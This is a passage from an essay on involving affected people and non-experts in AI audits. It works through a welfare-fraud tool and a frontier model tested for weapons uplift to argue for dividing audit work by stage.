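
Some audit material would be dangerous if it leaked, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. That is a good reason to restrict access to the material, but not always a reason to exclude people from the audit. A panel can discuss how much risk to accept without reading instructions for making a pathogen. It would need a summary, however, and whoever writes the summary can influence the panel's answer. An independent specialist with full access could check the summary before the panel sees it.

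Wider participation may also make it less clear who is responsible for a verdict. If engineers, users and campaigners all contribute, each can blame the others when the verdict is wrong. Hartmann and colleagues report a related concern from the AI Now Institute that outside audits shift responsibility from companies to researchers and communities who lack the resources to carry it. A table of responsibilities, like the one in the framework by Kim and colleagues, would partly solve this by naming one auditor to sign the verdict and record any disagreement from participants. The company would remain responsible for the system.

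Recruiting and preparing people also costs money and delays the result. Sloane and colleagues, who support deeper participation, concede that consultation is often too expensive for companies that want to expand quickly. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, engaging stakeholders, experts and independent auditors got the least support of the 16 categories of requirements, although 76% of ratings were still favourable. One practitioner warned against overburdening low-risk systems. More than half of respondents were aged 18 to 24, and about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, so the survey is a poor guide to what experienced auditors think.

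Recruitment, preparation and staff time would probably cost more than participants' fees. At the Scottish workshops' rate, fees for a 12-person session would total £480, a tiny fraction of the estimated cost of even the least thorough frontier audit. A standing panel that had already learned the basics would delay an audit less, though its members might gradually come to think like the auditors. Including people without AI expertise may not be worth the effort for a low-risk tool, such as one that sorts holiday photos.

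### Dividing the work by stage

Most of these objections apply to only some parts of an audit. That suggests a compromise in which a wide range of people help choose the questions and spot harms, specialists do the measuring, and both groups help judge what is acceptable. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has been exploring something similar since August 2024 for AI tools used in humanitarian crises. Its proposed "AI Safety Label" combines a technical review, an assessment of the organisation behind the tool, and community feedback on whether the risks are socially acceptable.

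The table applies the compromise to two very different systems.

| Stage | A tool that looks for welfare fraud | A frontier model tested for help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and spotting harms | recipients, caseworkers and advice groups say what goes wrong | specialists identify the routes to a weapon; the public says which losses matter most |
| Measuring | statisticians analyse past cases | vetted specialists run the tests, some of them on novices |
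| Judging what is acceptable | recipients and other residents advise elected officials | a citizens' panel advises legislators or a regulator |

#### The welfare tool

Hartmann and colleagues report that Rotterdam's algorithm was biased against immigrants and often labelled them as fraudsters. Suppose another city has a similar tool and 10,000 welfare recipients, 500 of whom are committing fraud. With a low cut-off, the tool flags 300 people who are committing fraud and 700 who are innocent. With a high cut-off, it flags 200 who are committing fraud and 200 who are innocent.

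Statisticians can calculate that the low cut-off catches 100 more fraudsters but also leads to investigations of 500 more innocent people, or five for every extra fraudster. Whether that is too many depends on what an investigation does to an innocent person, which recipients can describe better than statisticians can. Other taxpayers also have a stake, so recipients should not be the only people on the panel.

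The compromise works fairly well here because the harm is common and the city knows whom the tool affects. But the stages overlap. If past investigators recorded honest mistakes on forms as fraud, some of the 300 "fraudsters" are innocent too. Recipients and their advisers might notice this when the statisticians explain how they count fraud, so participants need a chance to question the measures before anyone runs the tests.

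Audits can also leave out questions because they are hard to measure. New York City's hiring law does not require auditors to check for disability discrimination. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology discussed the view that such discrimination would be too hard to measure, and said that better methods would remedy this. She also called for better representation of affected communities in developing risk assessments. If specialists alone decide what can be measured, they can exclude questions that other people chose without openly rejecting them.

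#### The frontier model

The case for relying on specialists is much stronger for rare catastrophes. No group of past victims can describe an attack that has never happened, and most people know nothing about how to make a pathogen. Those who do know could increase the risk by discussing it at a public workshop. So non-experts have little to add when auditors map the technical routes to a weapon or test whether a model helps with them. They may still be useful as test subjects, since a test of whether a model helps novices works best with real novices, but that role gives them no say in the audit.

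Expertise in AI is not in itself a reason to let specialists decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety plans of 12 AI companies. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of it would be too high. xAI's threshold for misuse was much lower, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These different thresholds show that the companies were making value judgements as well as technical ones. The study scored only what the companies had written, and the plans may have changed since.

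Many specialists do not want the companies to make these judgements alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk, though those third parties could also be experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes further and lists affected members of the public among those who should help to define acceptable risk. It does not list the public for two problems that are more technical: comparing different measures of risk and making decisions when the effects are hard to quantify.

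The compromise is weakest when nobody can measure the risk well. Suppose a citizens' panel will accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing 1,000 people. One specialist puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 1,000. The model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, so whoever chooses between the estimates decides whether it passes. The panel could insist that even the highest credible estimate be below its limit, but specialists would still have to say which estimates are credible.

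It is also unclear how well a panel would handle such tiny probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes that comparatively little research has examined how people with different levels of knowledge judge these risks or change their minds after a discussion. Because a catastrophe could affect anyone, no group has a special claim to be on the panel. Birhane and colleagues' argument for democratic institutions is therefore strongest here. A panel could help legislators set a limit, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

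### Evidence and values

Better studies could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could compare audits with and without affected people, check whether auditors without contracts report more bad news, and test whether two panels given the same evidence reach similar verdicts. They could also test whether people trust an audit more when it includes participants and, more importantly, whether they trust it less when the audit is bad.

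Some questions about audits are value judgments that no study can settle, such as how many innocent people a city may investigate to catch one more fraudster, or whether people deserve a say in an audit that would be equally accurate without them. Two people could agree on every figure in the welfare example and still choose different cut-offs. Evidence can still inform these judgments, because someone may change their mind after learning what an investigation involves.

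Birhane and colleagues warn that some benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may make participation look wasteful. This is fair, but supporters of participation should not use it to exempt every claim from testing. If they say participation makes audits more accurate, they should accept a comparison of accuracy between audits with and without it. If they say it gives people power, researchers can ask participants whether they felt they had any, and check whether the auditor or the company changed anything because of them.
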